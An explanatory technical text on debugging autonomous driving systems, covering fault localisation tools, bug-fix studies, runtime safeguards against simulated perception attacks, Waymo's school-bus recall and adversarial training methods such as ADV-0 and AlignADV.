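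Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems*, screened 2,000 search results from 2015 to early 2025 for research on locating and repairing such faults, and found only 15 papers that qualified. Ordinary debugging methods work badly on automated driving systems. Programmers often compare the lines of code that ran in failed tests with those that ran in passed tests, but nearly every module of an automated driving system runs in every scenario, often hundreds or thousands of times, so the comparison rules out little of the code.

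### From a crash to a suspect module

Before changing anything, the tester needs to reproduce the failure and measure how often it recurs. Shaw and colleagues note that even the order in which the operating system runs its tasks can change how an ADS behaves, so the same scenario may end differently each time. Suppose the crash recurs in 60% of runs. If the tester removes a parked van and the next run ends safely, that is only weak evidence that the van contributed to the crash, because 40% of runs end safely with the van in place. Four safe runs in a row are better evidence, since they would happen only 0.4⁴ ≈ 2.6% of the time if removing the van had no effect.

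Next, the tester groups similar failures so that engineers do not diagnose the same fault repeatedly. The grouping is provisional because similar crashes can have different causes, which the tester discovers only when a repair prevents some of the crashes in a group but not others.

The tester then reduces the scenario to the smallest set of road users that still produces the failure. With ten other road users there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets, so it is more practical to remove one road user at a time, putting each back only if the crash stops happening without it. Shaw and colleagues warn of a "ripping effect", which occurs because road users also affect each other. A lorry that never comes near the ego vehicle may have delayed a car that does. Without the lorry, the car reaches the junction earlier and the crash disappears, although the ADS never responded to the lorry. The tester can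 check for this by removing the lorry and making the car follow its recorded path.

Finally, the tester assigns the failure to a module. One way is to replace a module's output with a correct one and rerun the scenario. If the car stops in time when the planner receives the true positions of all objects, perception is the likely cause. Shaw and colleagues describe a tool that uses counterfactual runs to identify the module and then the message that led to the violation. Like other current tools, it assumes a single cause. But a late detection and a planner that drives too fast past parked vans may both be necessary for a crash, and repairing either could prevent it.

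### Typical error patterns in the truck crashes

Warner and colleagues studied hundreds of simulated truck crashes, all caused by errors in the perceived position of a car cutting in. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which describes long lists of numbers with a few shared patterns, to look for what the errors had in common.

Each crash supplies a noise trajectory **x**, the list of position errors at every time step. Let **μ** be the average trajectory over all the crashes. PCA finds the direction in which the trajectories differ most from this average, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining difference, and so on. If the columns of *V*ₖ are the first *k* of these directions, then

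**z** = (**x** − **μ**)*V*ₖ

replaces the whole trajectory with *k* coordinates, and

**x̂** = **z***V*ₖᵀ + **μ**

converts the coordinates back into an approximate trajectory. For example, suppose the average sideways errors over three steps are 0, 0.2 and 0.4 metres, and the main direction is (0, 0.6, 0.8). A crash with a coordinate of 0.5 then has errors of about 0, 0.5 and 0.8 metres, so one number stands for three.

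Warner and colleagues applied this to 300 crashes from adaptive stress testing. They used K-means, which sorts points into a chosen number of groups around central points, and found three clusters. They converted the clusters back into typical noise trajectories, which they call "eigenfailures", and applied these in the simulator. The truck crashed in every scenario they tried. The largest values in the components came just before the collision, so engineers can focus on that moment.

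The sideways errors followed nearly the same pattern in every crash, while the lengthwise errors varied more and formed separate groups. Warner and colleagues conclude that lengthwise error has more effect on the outcome of the cut-in, but the spread alone does not show this. All 300 runs ended in a crash, so the analysis compares crashes with each other and not with safe runs. The sideways pattern may appear in every crash because a crash requires it, and Warner and colleagues themselves describe a leftward error as necessary. The noise model also allows much larger errors lengthwise than sideways. Replaying each crash with only the lengthwise errors, and then with only the sideways ones, would show which has more effect.

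The first three components explain only 40% of the variance, so the typical trajectories leave out most of the detail in the originals. They still cause crashes, which suggests the missing detail was mostly unimportant. But the three clusters come from one adversary that had already converged on a narrow kind of attack, so they may be three versions of one weakness. The method also examines only the planner's input, so engineers learn which perception errors the truck cannot tolerate but still have to find out why the planner responds to those errors as it does.

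### Changing both the scenario and the software

Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *ROCAS*, go further into the software. Their tool looks for the road user or object that triggered an accident and for the software setting that made the system vulnerable to it. In their main example, LAV, an open-source research system, stops without warning in a roundabout. A neural network estimates the probability that the car should brake, and the car makes an emergency stop if the estimate exceeds 0.1. A red truck ahead looks a little like a red traffic light, so the estimate rises to about 0.2. ROCAS works through the case as follows:

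1. It rebuilds the accident in a simulator from the recorded positions of all road users.
2. It changes the surroundings but not the software, looking for the smallest change that prevents the accident. Without the red truck, the car drives on, so the truck is the trigger.
3. It compares the messages between modules in the accident run and in the new, safe run, to find the module that deviated first.
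4. It restores the original scenario and changes that module's settings, again looking for the smallest change that prevents the accident. Raising the braking threshold to 0.5 works, while raising the speed limit does not.

In the fourth step, the car must also drive almost exactly as it originally did until shortly before the accident. Otherwise, the tool could prevent every accident by keeping the car parked.

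ROCAS compares two messages by calculating a difference score from 0 (identical) to 1 (entirely different). It compares the values in the messages and averages the results at each level. If two planning messages name the same lane but differ in two of four path points, the score is (0 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.25. Some difference is normal because no two runs are identical, so the tool looks for a sudden rise above the usual score and traces it back from the control module to the earliest module in the chain.

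Limiting the search to one module reduces the number of settings to search by 85.8% on average. Apollo has 1,114 settings, and its four main modules have between 55 and 222 each. Without this reduction, the search found no faulty setting within 12 hours.

Feng and colleagues tested ROCAS on 144 simulated accidents of 12 types, taken from earlier research that had already confirmed the causes. It found the responsible setting for ten types. Four of them show what the results look like:

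| Accident | Change to the scenario that prevented it | Change to the software that prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo treats a slowly moving car as stationary and hits it | Car's speed from 0.98 to 1.2 m/s | Speed below which an object counts as stationary, from 0.99 to 0.50 m/s |
| Apollo stops behind two stationary cars although it could pass between them | One car moved by 5 centimetres | Sideways safety margin from 0.6 to 0.2 metres |
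| LAV mistakes a red truck for a red light | Truck removed | Braking threshold from 0.10 to 0.20 |
| LAV stops for a traffic light that applies to another road | Light changed from red to green | Braking threshold from 0.10 to 0.90 |

The results help to diagnose failures, but using them as repairs is risky. With a braking threshold of 0.90, the car might drive through a genuine red light that the network recognises with 80% confidence. Lowering the speed below which Apollo treats an object as stationary doesn't remove the problem, because Apollo would still misjudge a car creeping forward at 0.4 m/s. In the red truck case, the network still makes the same misjudgement, and the new threshold only hides it. Feng and colleagues say that ROCAS can help to fine-tune settings but not to fix them. They checked for side effects in 200 further runs, and the car completed more journeys with every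 changed setting than with the original. But these runs were small variations of the original accidents, so they may not have included the situations in which the new settings are dangerous.

The two types that ROCAS could not resolve involved missing functions, which no setting can supply. In one, other vehicles hit the stationary ego vehicle from the side or behind, and the software had no function for avoiding this. In the other, the ego vehicle had no feasible route to its destination and wandered off the road. ROCAS also can't assign a fault to a module in an end-to-end system and can identify only the trigger.

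### What developers usually have to fix

Past fixes in open-source projects give some idea of which faults developers repair. *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) examined 1,331 fixes in Apollo and Autoware. It sorted them into 15 patterns by the form of the code change and 27 by its purpose. The most common patterns were improvements to path planning, corrections to the flow of data, and changes to "if" statements, which determine whether a piece of code runs.

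An earlier study of bugs, which Shaw and colleagues summarise, also found that failures were concentrated in planning and that wrong settings and wrongly implemented algorithms were common. The average repair changed 104 lines of code, which makes automatic repair difficult. No tool yet automatically finds the lines responsible for a failure.

The emphasis on planning contrasts with attack research up to 2021, which dealt mostly with perception. The two kinds of evidence do not conflict, because a project's history contains only faults that somebody noticed and repaired in code. If developers fix a perception network by retraining it, the fix may never appear as a code change, so these studies probably undercount perception faults.

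Some planning faults come from features that work properly alone but interfere with each other. Lane keeping may command the car to hold its course while pedestrian avoidance commands it to swerve, so the software needs rules for which command takes priority. Shaw and colleagues describe a tool that rearranges such rules with a genetic algorithm until the failing scenarios pass. They warn that automatic repairs can become too specialised to the tests, so the tester should reserve some scenarios solely for checking the repaired system.

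Engineers can also change selected weights in a neural network without retraining all of it. But the same weights affect how the network handles other inputs, so a correction for one kind of pedestrian may cause errors with another. One tool in the survey tries to limit these errors by reassessing which weights are suspect during the repair.

### Protections that act while the car is driving

A developer who can't yet remove a fault may still be able to add safeguards that prevent it from causing a crash. Shaw and colleagues describe two. One is an independent second planner, whose path the system compares with the main planner's. If the main path is not feasible, the car follows the last safe path. The other is a supervisor module that monitors all the other modules and triggers an emergency response when one of them leaves its safe range. The developer can also have the system compare sensors,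 so that it can disregard a camera when its data do not fit the other measurements.

These protections take effect immediately and can cover failures that no tester has found. But they can intervene when nothing is wrong, or prevent each other from working. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested several of them together on openpilot, the driver-assistance system also used in the manoeuvre tests described earlier.

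The researchers altered openpilot's perception outputs in a simulator instead of using real patches, and based the size of the changes on effects that earlier research had measured with patches. One attack changed the perceived distance to the car ahead by 10 to 38 metres, another changed the planned curvature of the path by 3%, and a mixed attack did both. They ran each attack 120 times, with ten repetitions for each combination of six traffic scenarios and two starting distances. Without any protection, every run ended in an accident, meaning a collision or a lane departure.

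The protections were:

- automatic emergency braking (AEB), which used either the corrupted distance or an independent sensor;
- a simulated driver who responded to danger after 2.5 seconds by braking or steering;
- limits on openpilot's commands, which allowed no more than 2 m/s² of acceleration and 3.5 m/s² of braking;
- a neural network that calculated its own steering and speed commands from uncorrupted data, and took over when openpilot's commands differed too much from them.

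The table shows the share of accidents that each combination prevented:

| Protection | Distance attack | Curvature attack | Mixed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEB with corrupted data | 19.2% | 40.0% | 25.8% |
| AEB with an independent sensor | 100% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| Driver | 40.0% | 48.3% | 69.2% |
| Neural network | 32.5% | 40.0% | 23.1% |
| Driver and command limits | 45.0% | 45.8% | 38.3% |
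| Driver, command limits and AEB with corrupted data | 50.8% | 47.3% | 50.0% |
| Driver, command limits and AEB with an independent sensor | 100% | 53.3% | 51.7% |

A backup that shares its input with the main system is likely to fail at the same moment. The clearest result came from the distance attack, in which AEB prevented every accident when it had its own sensor, but fewer than a fifth when it relied on the same corrupted distance as openpilot.

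Under the mixed attack, the protections interfered with each other. The driver alone prevented 69.2% of the accidents. Adding the command limits reduced this to 38.3%, and adding AEB as well raised it to 50% to 51.7%. The limits, or the way the simulation combined them with the driver, therefore look like the main cause of the drop. Chen and colleagues instead attribute it to AEB, which had priority and overrode the driver's steering. A run with the driver and AEB but no limits would help separate the effects, but the study does not include one.

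The neural network caused a different kind of trouble. It compares its own command with openpilot's at every step and adds up the differences:

*S*(*t* + 1) = max{0, *S*(*t*) + δ − *b*}

Here δ is the latest difference and *b* is an allowance for normal disagreement. When *S* exceeds a threshold, the network takes over. In the distance attack, this reduced forward collisions from 82.5% of runs to 1.7%, but lane departures and side collisions rose from 17.5% to 65.8%. Counting only forward collisions would have made the network look almost completely successful.

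Command limits can also stop the system from braking hard enough. In the earlier truck example, even the 30-metre cut-in required 3.8 m/s² of braking, more than openpilot's limit allows. Such a limit protects the car behind from sudden, needless braking, but makes the vehicle depend on AEB or a driver in an emergency.

Prevention rates also appear to depend on the driver's reaction time and road friction. Against the curvature attack, a driver who reacted in 1 second prevented 77.5% of accidents, while one who took 3.5 seconds prevented 40%. With the driver, the command limits and corrupted AEB all active, cutting road friction by 75% reduced the prevention rate from 47.3% to 18.3%. A robotaxi has no driver, so it lacks the protection that worked best against the mixed attack.

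The experiment may overstate the benefit of AEB for two reasons. First, the simulated AEB intervened early. Its first stage applied 90% braking when the time to collision fell below the car's speed in m/s divided by 3.8, which is 5.3 seconds at 20 m/s. In cut-ins without an attack, the time to collision fell to 2.33 seconds, yet openpilot avoided an accident in 19 of 20 runs. This AEB would probably have braked hard in many of those runs, and Chen and colleagues do not report the number of needless stops. Second, openpilot had accidents in 12 of 120 runs without an attack, ten of them when the car ahead stopped suddenly, so some of the accidents that AEB prevented may have had little to do with the attack.

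### Waymo's school-bus recall

Driving in traffic is the only way to find out whether a repair works. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the vehicles slowed or stopped for a bus, but in certain circumstances moved off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The report also mentions features that keep the vehicle from impeding priority vehicles, so a rule meant to prevent one kind of failure may have contributed to another.

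*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the recall covered software from the 20 August 2025 release up to, but not including, the 5 November release. This suggests that an update introduced the fault, which regression tests are supposed to catch. However, Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that Atlanta's schools had recorded violations since May 2025, so part of the problem may be older.

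Waymo distributed the repair much faster than the Jeep's manufacturer had. The Washington Times (2025) reports that all 3,067 vehicles received new software between 5 and 17 November. But the violations continued. In a letter in NHTSA's files, the school district, Austin ISD, counted five after Waymo gave an assurance on 5 November that updates were in place. In one, the car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Some of the five may have involved cars that had not yet received the update, but school officials identified at least three violations after 17 November. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the district's total had reached 24 by mid-January, even though Waymo had tested its software with the district's buses in December.

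When a failure recurs, it may have a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one such recurrence. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up students. The car then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Nobody was hurt.

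If this preliminary account is accurate, the car's initial response was correct and the human's answer was wrong. An engineer who reran the original failures in simulation with only the software might have found nothing wrong. To catch this failure, a tester would have to include the remote assistants and give them realistic images, limited time and some ambiguous buses. The developer could also add a cross-check so that a single mistaken answer cannot override what the car's sensors have detected.

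In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the incidents. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026.

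That is encouraging, but a citation requires a camera on the bus and somebody who reports the violation, and the period includes the summer holidays. Waymo's own records would be better evidence. By the calculation used earlier for failure-free miles, about 30,000 encounters without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the cars illegally pass fewer than one in 10,000 stopped buses. Waymo's chief safety officer told a local station that its cars meet thousands of school buses a week, so a few months of the school year should provide enough encounters.

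## Retraining the driving policy on the failures found

A learned driving policy has no single line of code that makes it brake too late, so developers usually have to train it further instead of correcting a threshold or an "if" statement by hand. In adversarial training, they train the policy on conditions chosen to make it fail, so they can use the failures found in a penetration test. The result depends heavily on which failures they train it on.

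### The training game

A driving policy typically earns rewards for progress and speed and loses points for collisions and for leaving the road. The total over a run is its return. Adversarial training adds an adversary that tries to make the same return as low as possible. Let θ be the weights of the driving policy, ψ the settings of the adversary, and *J*(θ, ψ) the average return when the two meet. The objective is then

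max over θ of [ min over ψ of *J*(θ, ψ) ]

The inner part is the policy's worst result against any permitted adversary, and the outer part looks for the policy whose worst result is best. Such a game is zero-sum, because one side gains what the other loses. Much depends on what the adversary may do, as an example with invented returns shows:

| Policy | Ordinary traffic | Cut-in that leaves room to brake | Cut-in that leaves no room |
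|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk | 50 | −20 | −50 |
| Careful | 45 | 35 | −50 |
| Barely moving | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If the adversary has to leave room, the worst results are −20, 35 and 5, and the careful policy is best. Its robustness lowers its score in ordinary traffic by 5 points. If the adversary may also cut in without leaving room, the worst results are −50, −50 and 5, and the best policy by this objective is the one that barely moves. The objective doesn't account for how rare such cut-ins are.

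Training alternates between improving the driving policy against a fixed adversary and improving the adversary against the new policy. The game between them cannot be solved directly because most simulators provide no gradients for the traffic.

### One turn each

The simplest approach trains an adversary once, then retrains the driving policy once against it. Sharif and Marijan (2021), in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving*, trained two simulated cars to cross a T-junction in CARLA using camera images. They then froze both cars' policies and trained a third car as the adversary. One version of the adversary earned extra reward for collisions and for leaving the road, and the other only for leaving the road. Finally, they froze the adversary's policy and trained the original two cars for another 306 runs with it present.

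The table gives the rate of collisions with other cars. It is an average error rate within a run, not the share of runs that ended in a crash.

| Test | First car | Second car |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0% | 0% |
| Collision-seeking adversary, before retraining | 19.5% | 9.6% |
| Collision-seeking adversary, after retraining against it | 25.6% | 39.3% |
| Off-road adversary, before retraining | 54.8% | 40.5% |
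| Off-road adversary, after retraining against it | 8.3% | 7.0% |

Retraining worked well against the adversary that wandered off the road, but it made the cars do worse against the one that tried to crash into them. Sharif and Marijan explain that the cars could seldom recover once the collision-seeking adversary hit them, so they had little chance to learn how to avoid it. The off-road adversary kept its distance but confused the cars with its odd behaviour, which they could learn to ignore.

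Some of the improvement may have come from extra practice alone. Without an adversary, the original cars left their lanes at rates of 9.3% and 28.3%. After retraining against the off-road adversary, the rates were 3.6% and 16.9%, even with the adversary present. The study did not give the original cars another 306 practice runs in ordinary traffic, which would have been a fair comparison. It also reports no results for the retrained cars without an adversary, so it is unclear whether their ordinary driving changed.

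In *Adversarial Testing with Reinforcement Learning*, Doreste, Biagiola and Tonella ran a similar experiment on a simulated two-lane highway. The ego vehicle starts behind the adversary and decides once a second whether to change lane, speed up, slow down or carry on. The adversary begins as a copy of the ego vehicle's policy, so it can already drive, and earns extra reward as the gap between them closes. A run ends after 30 seconds, or earlier if there is a collision or the ego vehicle overtakes. Ending the run when the ego vehicle overtakes prevents the adversary from hitting it from behind.

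| Driver in front | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|
| Rule-based driver, before any attack | 1% |
| Random actions | 39% |
| Trained adversary | 95% |
| Trained adversary, after the ego vehicle's retraining | 0% |

Each figure is an average over ten training runs or repetitions, with thousands of test runs for each. The retrained car escaped the same adversary every time, so the earlier crashes were probably avoidable.

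The retrained car escaped by dropping to the lowest speed the simulator allowed, 20 m/s, and staying there. Before retraining, it had reached the maximum of 30 m/s within about four seconds. Doreste and colleagues summarise the new strategy as "drive slow, drive safe" and accept that it may reduce driving quality.

The slow driving results from the reward. At 30 m/s in the right-hand lane, the car earns 1 point per second. At 20 m/s it earns (0.1 + 1) / 1.5 ≈ 0.73, because speed accounts for only 0.4 of a total range of 1.5. Thirty seconds of slow driving therefore earn about 22 points, while a crash after three seconds leaves the car with fewer than 3. Overtaking also ended the run, so the car earned nothing more. Doreste and colleagues suggest a smaller collision penalty for developers who want the car to drive more boldly, but they had not yet tried it.

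### Too much caution and too little variety

These two experiments show most of what can go wrong with a single round of retraining. Training on unavoidable crashes can make a policy too cautious, as Liu and colleagues warned. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) give the same warning in *From Attacks to Curricula*. They explain that in such crashes the policy gets a large penalty whatever it does, so the training algorithm cannot tell good actions from bad ones and may fail altogether.

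Even when the retraining leaves out unavoidable crashes, the car can learn to drive slowly. The crashes caused by Doreste and colleagues' adversary were apparently avoidable, but the car still slowed down because that was the easiest way to satisfy the reward. A developer can discourage this by including ordinary traffic in the retraining and measuring speed and completed journeys as well as collisions.

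Training against a frozen adversary also becomes less useful once the car has learned to handle it. After the retraining, Doreste and colleagues' adversary caused no crashes, so more practice against it would have added little. A new adversary, trained against the slower car, might have found another weakness, but they did not try this. The 0% crash rate therefore shows only that the car had learned to deal with one adversary.

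### ADV-0 and the choice of attack

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents ADV-0, a method in which the adversary keeps changing along with the policy. It uses recorded traffic scenes from Waymo's open motion dataset, rebuilt in a simulator called MetaDrive. A neural network, the generator, has already learned from such recordings how vehicles usually move. Training then works as follows:

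1. The generator proposes several paths that another vehicle in the scene could plausibly take.
2. The program estimates the return the current driving policy would earn against each path.
3. It draws one path at random, favouring those with low returns.
4. It runs the scene with that path and trains the driving policy on the result.
5. In alternate phases, it trains the generator to propose damaging paths more often.

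The rule for drawing a path comes from a trade-off. The adversary should lower the policy's return, but its behaviour should not stray far from that of real traffic. If *p*(*Y*) is the probability of path *Y* in ordinary traffic and *J*(*Y*) the policy's return against it, the best compromise is to draw paths with probability

*p**(*Y*) ∝ *p*(*Y*) exp(−*J*(*Y*) / τ)

The temperature τ sets the balance between how likely a path is in ordinary traffic and how much it lowers the return. A path that is *e* ≈ 2.7 times less likely than another is drawn just as often if it lowers the return by τ more. Adaptive stress testing weighs likelihood against harm in a similar way, but it searches for a single best failure, while this formula gives every path some chance of being drawn.

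The generator's proposals already reflect *p*(*Y*), so the program only has to apply the exponential part. With *K* proposals, it draws number *k* with probability

*P*(*k*) = exp(−*J*ₖ / τ) / [exp(−*J*₁ / τ) + … + exp(−*J*_K / τ)]

Suppose there are three proposals, against which the policy would earn 10, 5 and 0. With τ = 5, the exponentials are e⁻² ≈ 0.135, e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368 and e⁰ = 1, which add up to 1.503. Dividing each by the total gives the middle row of the table:

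| Temperature | Return 10 | Return 5 | Return 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 20 | 25.4% | 32.7% | 41.9% |
| τ = 5 | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% |
| τ = 1 | Under 0.01% | 0.7% | 99.3% |

The policy trains almost entirely on the worst case at τ = 1, while at τ = 20 it trains on a mixture that is not much more dangerous than the generator's ordinary proposals. In the ADV-0 experiments, training worked best at τ = 0.1. Lower temperatures probably overwhelmed the policy early in training, and τ = 5 made the attacks too weak. Developers cannot just copy the best value, because it depends on the scale of the returns. With the returns in the example, τ = 0.1 would select the worst path practically every time.

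Simulating every proposal would take too long, so ADV-0 estimates the returns. It keeps the policy's most recent paths through each scene and calculates geometrically whether a proposed path would cross them and how much progress the car would make. This assumes that the car would not react to the new path, but the estimates still work fairly well. In a check against 12,800 full simulations, they ranked pairs of proposals correctly 80% of the time. The attacks chosen this way left the policy with an average return of 29.9, compared with 27.6 for the actual worst attacks.

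The generator learns by preference optimisation, a method borrowed from the training of language models. From each scene, the program takes pairs of paths and labels as preferred the one that gives the policy the lower return. Let *r*(*Y*) be the probability that the current generator gives a path, divided by the probability that the original generator gave it. Training reduces

−log σ( τ [log *r*(preferred) − log *r*(rejected)] )

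where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the generator makes the preferred path more likely and the rejected path less likely, relative to where each started. The program skips pairs with nearly equal returns or nearly identical paths. It makes new pairs as the policy improves, so a path that no longer causes trouble loses its advantage.

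### Results for ADV-0

The researchers trained policies with six reinforcement-learning algorithms and five random starts for each. They compared ADV-0 with training on recorded traffic alone, with a hand-written adversary, and with CAT, an earlier method of adversarial training from 2023. Each cell gives the collision rate and then the average share of the route completed:

| Policy trained on | Recorded traffic | CAT's adversary | SAGE's adversary | Hand-written adversary |
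|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 20.9% / 69.2% | 36.8% / 64.2% | 33.9% / 62.5% | 31.0% / 63.8% |
| Hand-written adversary | 20.1% / 68.2% | 31.1% / 65.0% | 31.2% / 64.2% | 27.9% / 64.1% |
| CAT | 18.3% / 72.0% | 31.3% / 66.7% | 30.7% / 66.0% | 26.1% / 67.6% |
| ADV-0 with a fixed generator | 16.7% / 71.9% | 29.9% / 67.7% | 27.0% / 67.2% | 23.9% / 67.9% |
| ADV-0 with a learning generator | 15.9% / 74.2% | 27.1% / 70.4% | 26.3% / 69.9% | 21.7% / 71.0% |

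The SAGE column gives the fairest comparison, because none of the policies trained on scenarios from that generator. On these scenarios, ADV-0 reduced the collision rate from 33.9% to 26.3%, and the cars completed more of their routes. Ordinary driving also improved, so these results show no sign of the slow, defensive style that Doreste and colleagues found.

The table only modestly supports the idea that the adversary must keep learning. Against SAGE, replacing CAT with the fixed generator lowered the collision rate by 3.7 points, and letting the generator learn lowered it by another 0.7, which is well within the variation between training runs. Learning helped route completion more, adding 2.7 points. But even with the fixed generator, the adversary still adapts, because the program chooses among the generator's proposals according to the current policy's weaknesses.

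ADV-0 also helped two planners trained to imitate recorded driving. The collision rate fell from 35.7% to 26.3% for one and from 39.6% to 30.5% for the other, with some loss of efficiency.

Another test used real dangerous moments, such as recordings where the time to collision fell below 0.4 seconds. With traffic that reacted to the car, policies trained with ADV-0 had near misses in 63% of these scenes, compared with 83% for policies trained with CAT and 90% for those trained on recorded traffic alone. This is better evidence than a test against an artificial adversary, because real drivers produced the situations. But the near-miss rate excludes collisions, so a policy could lower it by turning near misses into collisions. The average shortest time to collision rose from 0.59 to 0.99 seconds, which is still below the 1.5 seconds that Warner and colleagues counted as a near miss.

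The paper also proves a lower limit on how well the policy will do in real traffic:

real return ≥ return against the adversary − [γ √2 *V*_max / (1 − γ)] × √*D*

Here γ is the discount factor, *V*_max is the largest value any situation can have, and *D* measures how much the trained generator differs from the original. The proof assumes that real traffic also stays close to the original generator. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, the bracket equals 140 *V*_max. Even if *D* is only 0.01, the limit is 14 *V*_max below the return against the adversary, so it rules out almost nothing. The formula gives a reason to keep the adversary near ordinary traffic, but a developer could not use it as a safety guarantee.

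### AlignADV and the solvability constraint

ADV-0 keeps the other vehicle plausible, but a plausible manoeuvre can still leave the ego vehicle no way out. Mei and colleagues address this in AlignADV by adding a condition to the adversary's task. It should find the scenario *x* with the lowest return for the current policy, provided that

max over all policies π of *J*(π, *x*) ≥ δ

where δ is a minimum acceptable return. At least one possible driver must therefore be able to handle the scenario. In the invented example at the start, this would exclude the cut-in that leaves no room, provided that δ is higher than 5 so that barely moving does not count as a solution.

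Mei and colleagues use a single rule-based expert to judge whether a scenario is solvable, because nobody can try every policy. The expert is given the exact future path of every other vehicle. It brakes if one is about to hit it from the front or side, and speeds up if one is about to hit it from behind and the road ahead is clear. A scenario counts as solvable if the expert finishes at least 85% of the route without a collision.

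This check is stricter than the constraint because the expert does not swerve, so it may fail where a better driver would get through. It is also more lenient because the expert can use information about the future that no real driver has. In the earlier 15-metre cut-in, a truck that starts to brake only when the car enters its lane can't avoid the crash by braking. If it started a second earlier, it could slow from 25 to 18 m/s and have a gap of 18.5 metres when the car cuts in. It would then need only about 1.7 m/s² of braking. The check would therefore count the scenario as solvable, although an ordinary policy might have had no reason to brake in time. Giving the expert only the information available to the policy, with a fixed reaction delay, would make the test fairer.

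The program trains the generator on the expert's verdicts, again through preference optimisation. From 32 proposals per scene, it pairs solvable paths with unsolvable ones and makes the solvable ones more likely. The number of unsolvable paths fell from 606 to 20, and the share of solvable ones rose from 96.05% to 99.87%. The paths stayed about as dangerous and varied as before, and their shortest time to collision averaged 0.58 seconds.

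Only about 4% of the original proposals were unsolvable. The share may have been higher in training, because an adversary that picks the most dangerous of 32 proposals is more likely to pick an unsolvable one.

### Predicting what the policy can handle

AlignADV is also designed to avoid spending time on scenes the policy has already mastered. It keeps a library of ordinary and adversarial scenes and, every 25,000 simulation steps, predicts the chance *p* that the current policy would succeed in each one. It chooses each scene with a probability proportional to 1 − *p*. If the library held only three scenes, with *p* of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, it would choose them with probabilities of 6.7%, 33.3% and 60%. The share of runs that introduce a new attack rises from zero at the start to 90% halfway through training, so the policy learns to drive before it faces many attacks.

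This rule makes the solvability check more important. The policy's chance of success in an unsolvable scene would stay near zero however long it trained, so the program would keep selecting that scene.

The prediction avoids a full simulation by combining two kinds of information. The first is a "behavioural fingerprint", the policy's steering and acceleration in 149 standard situations. The second comes from 20 moments of an earlier run through the same scene. For each moment, the program computes the action the current policy would take and scores it using the policy's own value estimates and those of two previously trained experts.

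The predictor was right in 72.9% of cases. Among the 10% of cases where it was most confident of failure, 88.5% were failures. Removing the fingerprint lowered these figures only slightly, to 72.8% and 87.4%, although Mei and colleagues describe it as essential. Information about the particular scene mattered more. For example, removing the sequence of value estimates lowered the accuracy to 69.7%.

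The next table gives results on 98 scenes not used to train the driving policy. Each cell again shows the collision rate, followed by the share of the route completed.

| Training scenarios | Chosen by | Ordinary traffic | Adversarial traffic | Steps to fewer than 16% collisions in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | Chance | 18.7% / 73.7% | 40.3% / 65.8% | Not reached |
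| CAT | Chance | 16.0% / 75.7% | 35.8% / 67.7% | 950,002 |
| Solvable attacks | Chance | 14.8% / 77.8% | 33.3% / 70.1% | 692,842 |
| Solvable attacks | Fixed difficulty score | 14.7% / 74.5% | 35.5% / 66.2% | 876,497 |
| Solvable attacks | Policy's past results | 14.9% / 77.1% | 35.0% / 69.2% | 913,249 |
| Solvable attacks | Predicted success | 11.8% / 79.3% | 31.4% / 71.7% | 564,274 |

The complete method did best in every column. But with only 98 scenes, the improvement from 14.8% to 11.8% amounts to about three scenes. The paper does not identify the adversary behind the second test set, so it is unclear whether the policies had trained against it.

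Requiring scenarios to be solvable made a small difference by itself. Compared with CAT, it lowered the collision rate by 1.2 points in ordinary traffic and 2.5 points in adversarial traffic, and raised route completion by 2.1 and 2.4 points respectively. CAT's unfiltered attacks also improved ordinary driving compared with training on recorded traffic alone. Unsolvable scenarios seem to have slowed learning without causing the extreme caution that Mei and colleagues warn about, perhaps because there were so few of them.

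The headline saving of 40.6% compares the training steps needed to reach a 16% collision rate, which were 564,274 for the complete method and 950,002 for CAT. CAT's final collision rate was 15.95%, so it only just reached that threshold, near the end of training. A threshold of 17% could have produced a quite different saving. On the other measures that Mei and colleagues report, the complete method saved 31% to 32% of the steps. None of these figures includes the preparation. The researchers had to run the expert on thousands of proposals, train two expert policies and collect runs from many saved policies to train the predictor. A developer who retrains often could spread that work over many rounds, but for a single repair it might cancel the saving.

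### Protecting ordinary driving

AlignADV protects ordinary driving by keeping ordinary scenes in the training library. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, put the protection into the training objective instead. In their method, IGCARL, the adversary does not control any traffic. It slightly alters what the car observes about itself and the six nearest vehicles as it turns left across oncoming traffic in the SUMO simulator. The policy maximises its return under two limits:

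- In unaltered conditions, its actions must have a low risk of collision, as estimated by the adversary's own network.
- Its action must stay nearly the same whether or not the adversary has altered the observation.

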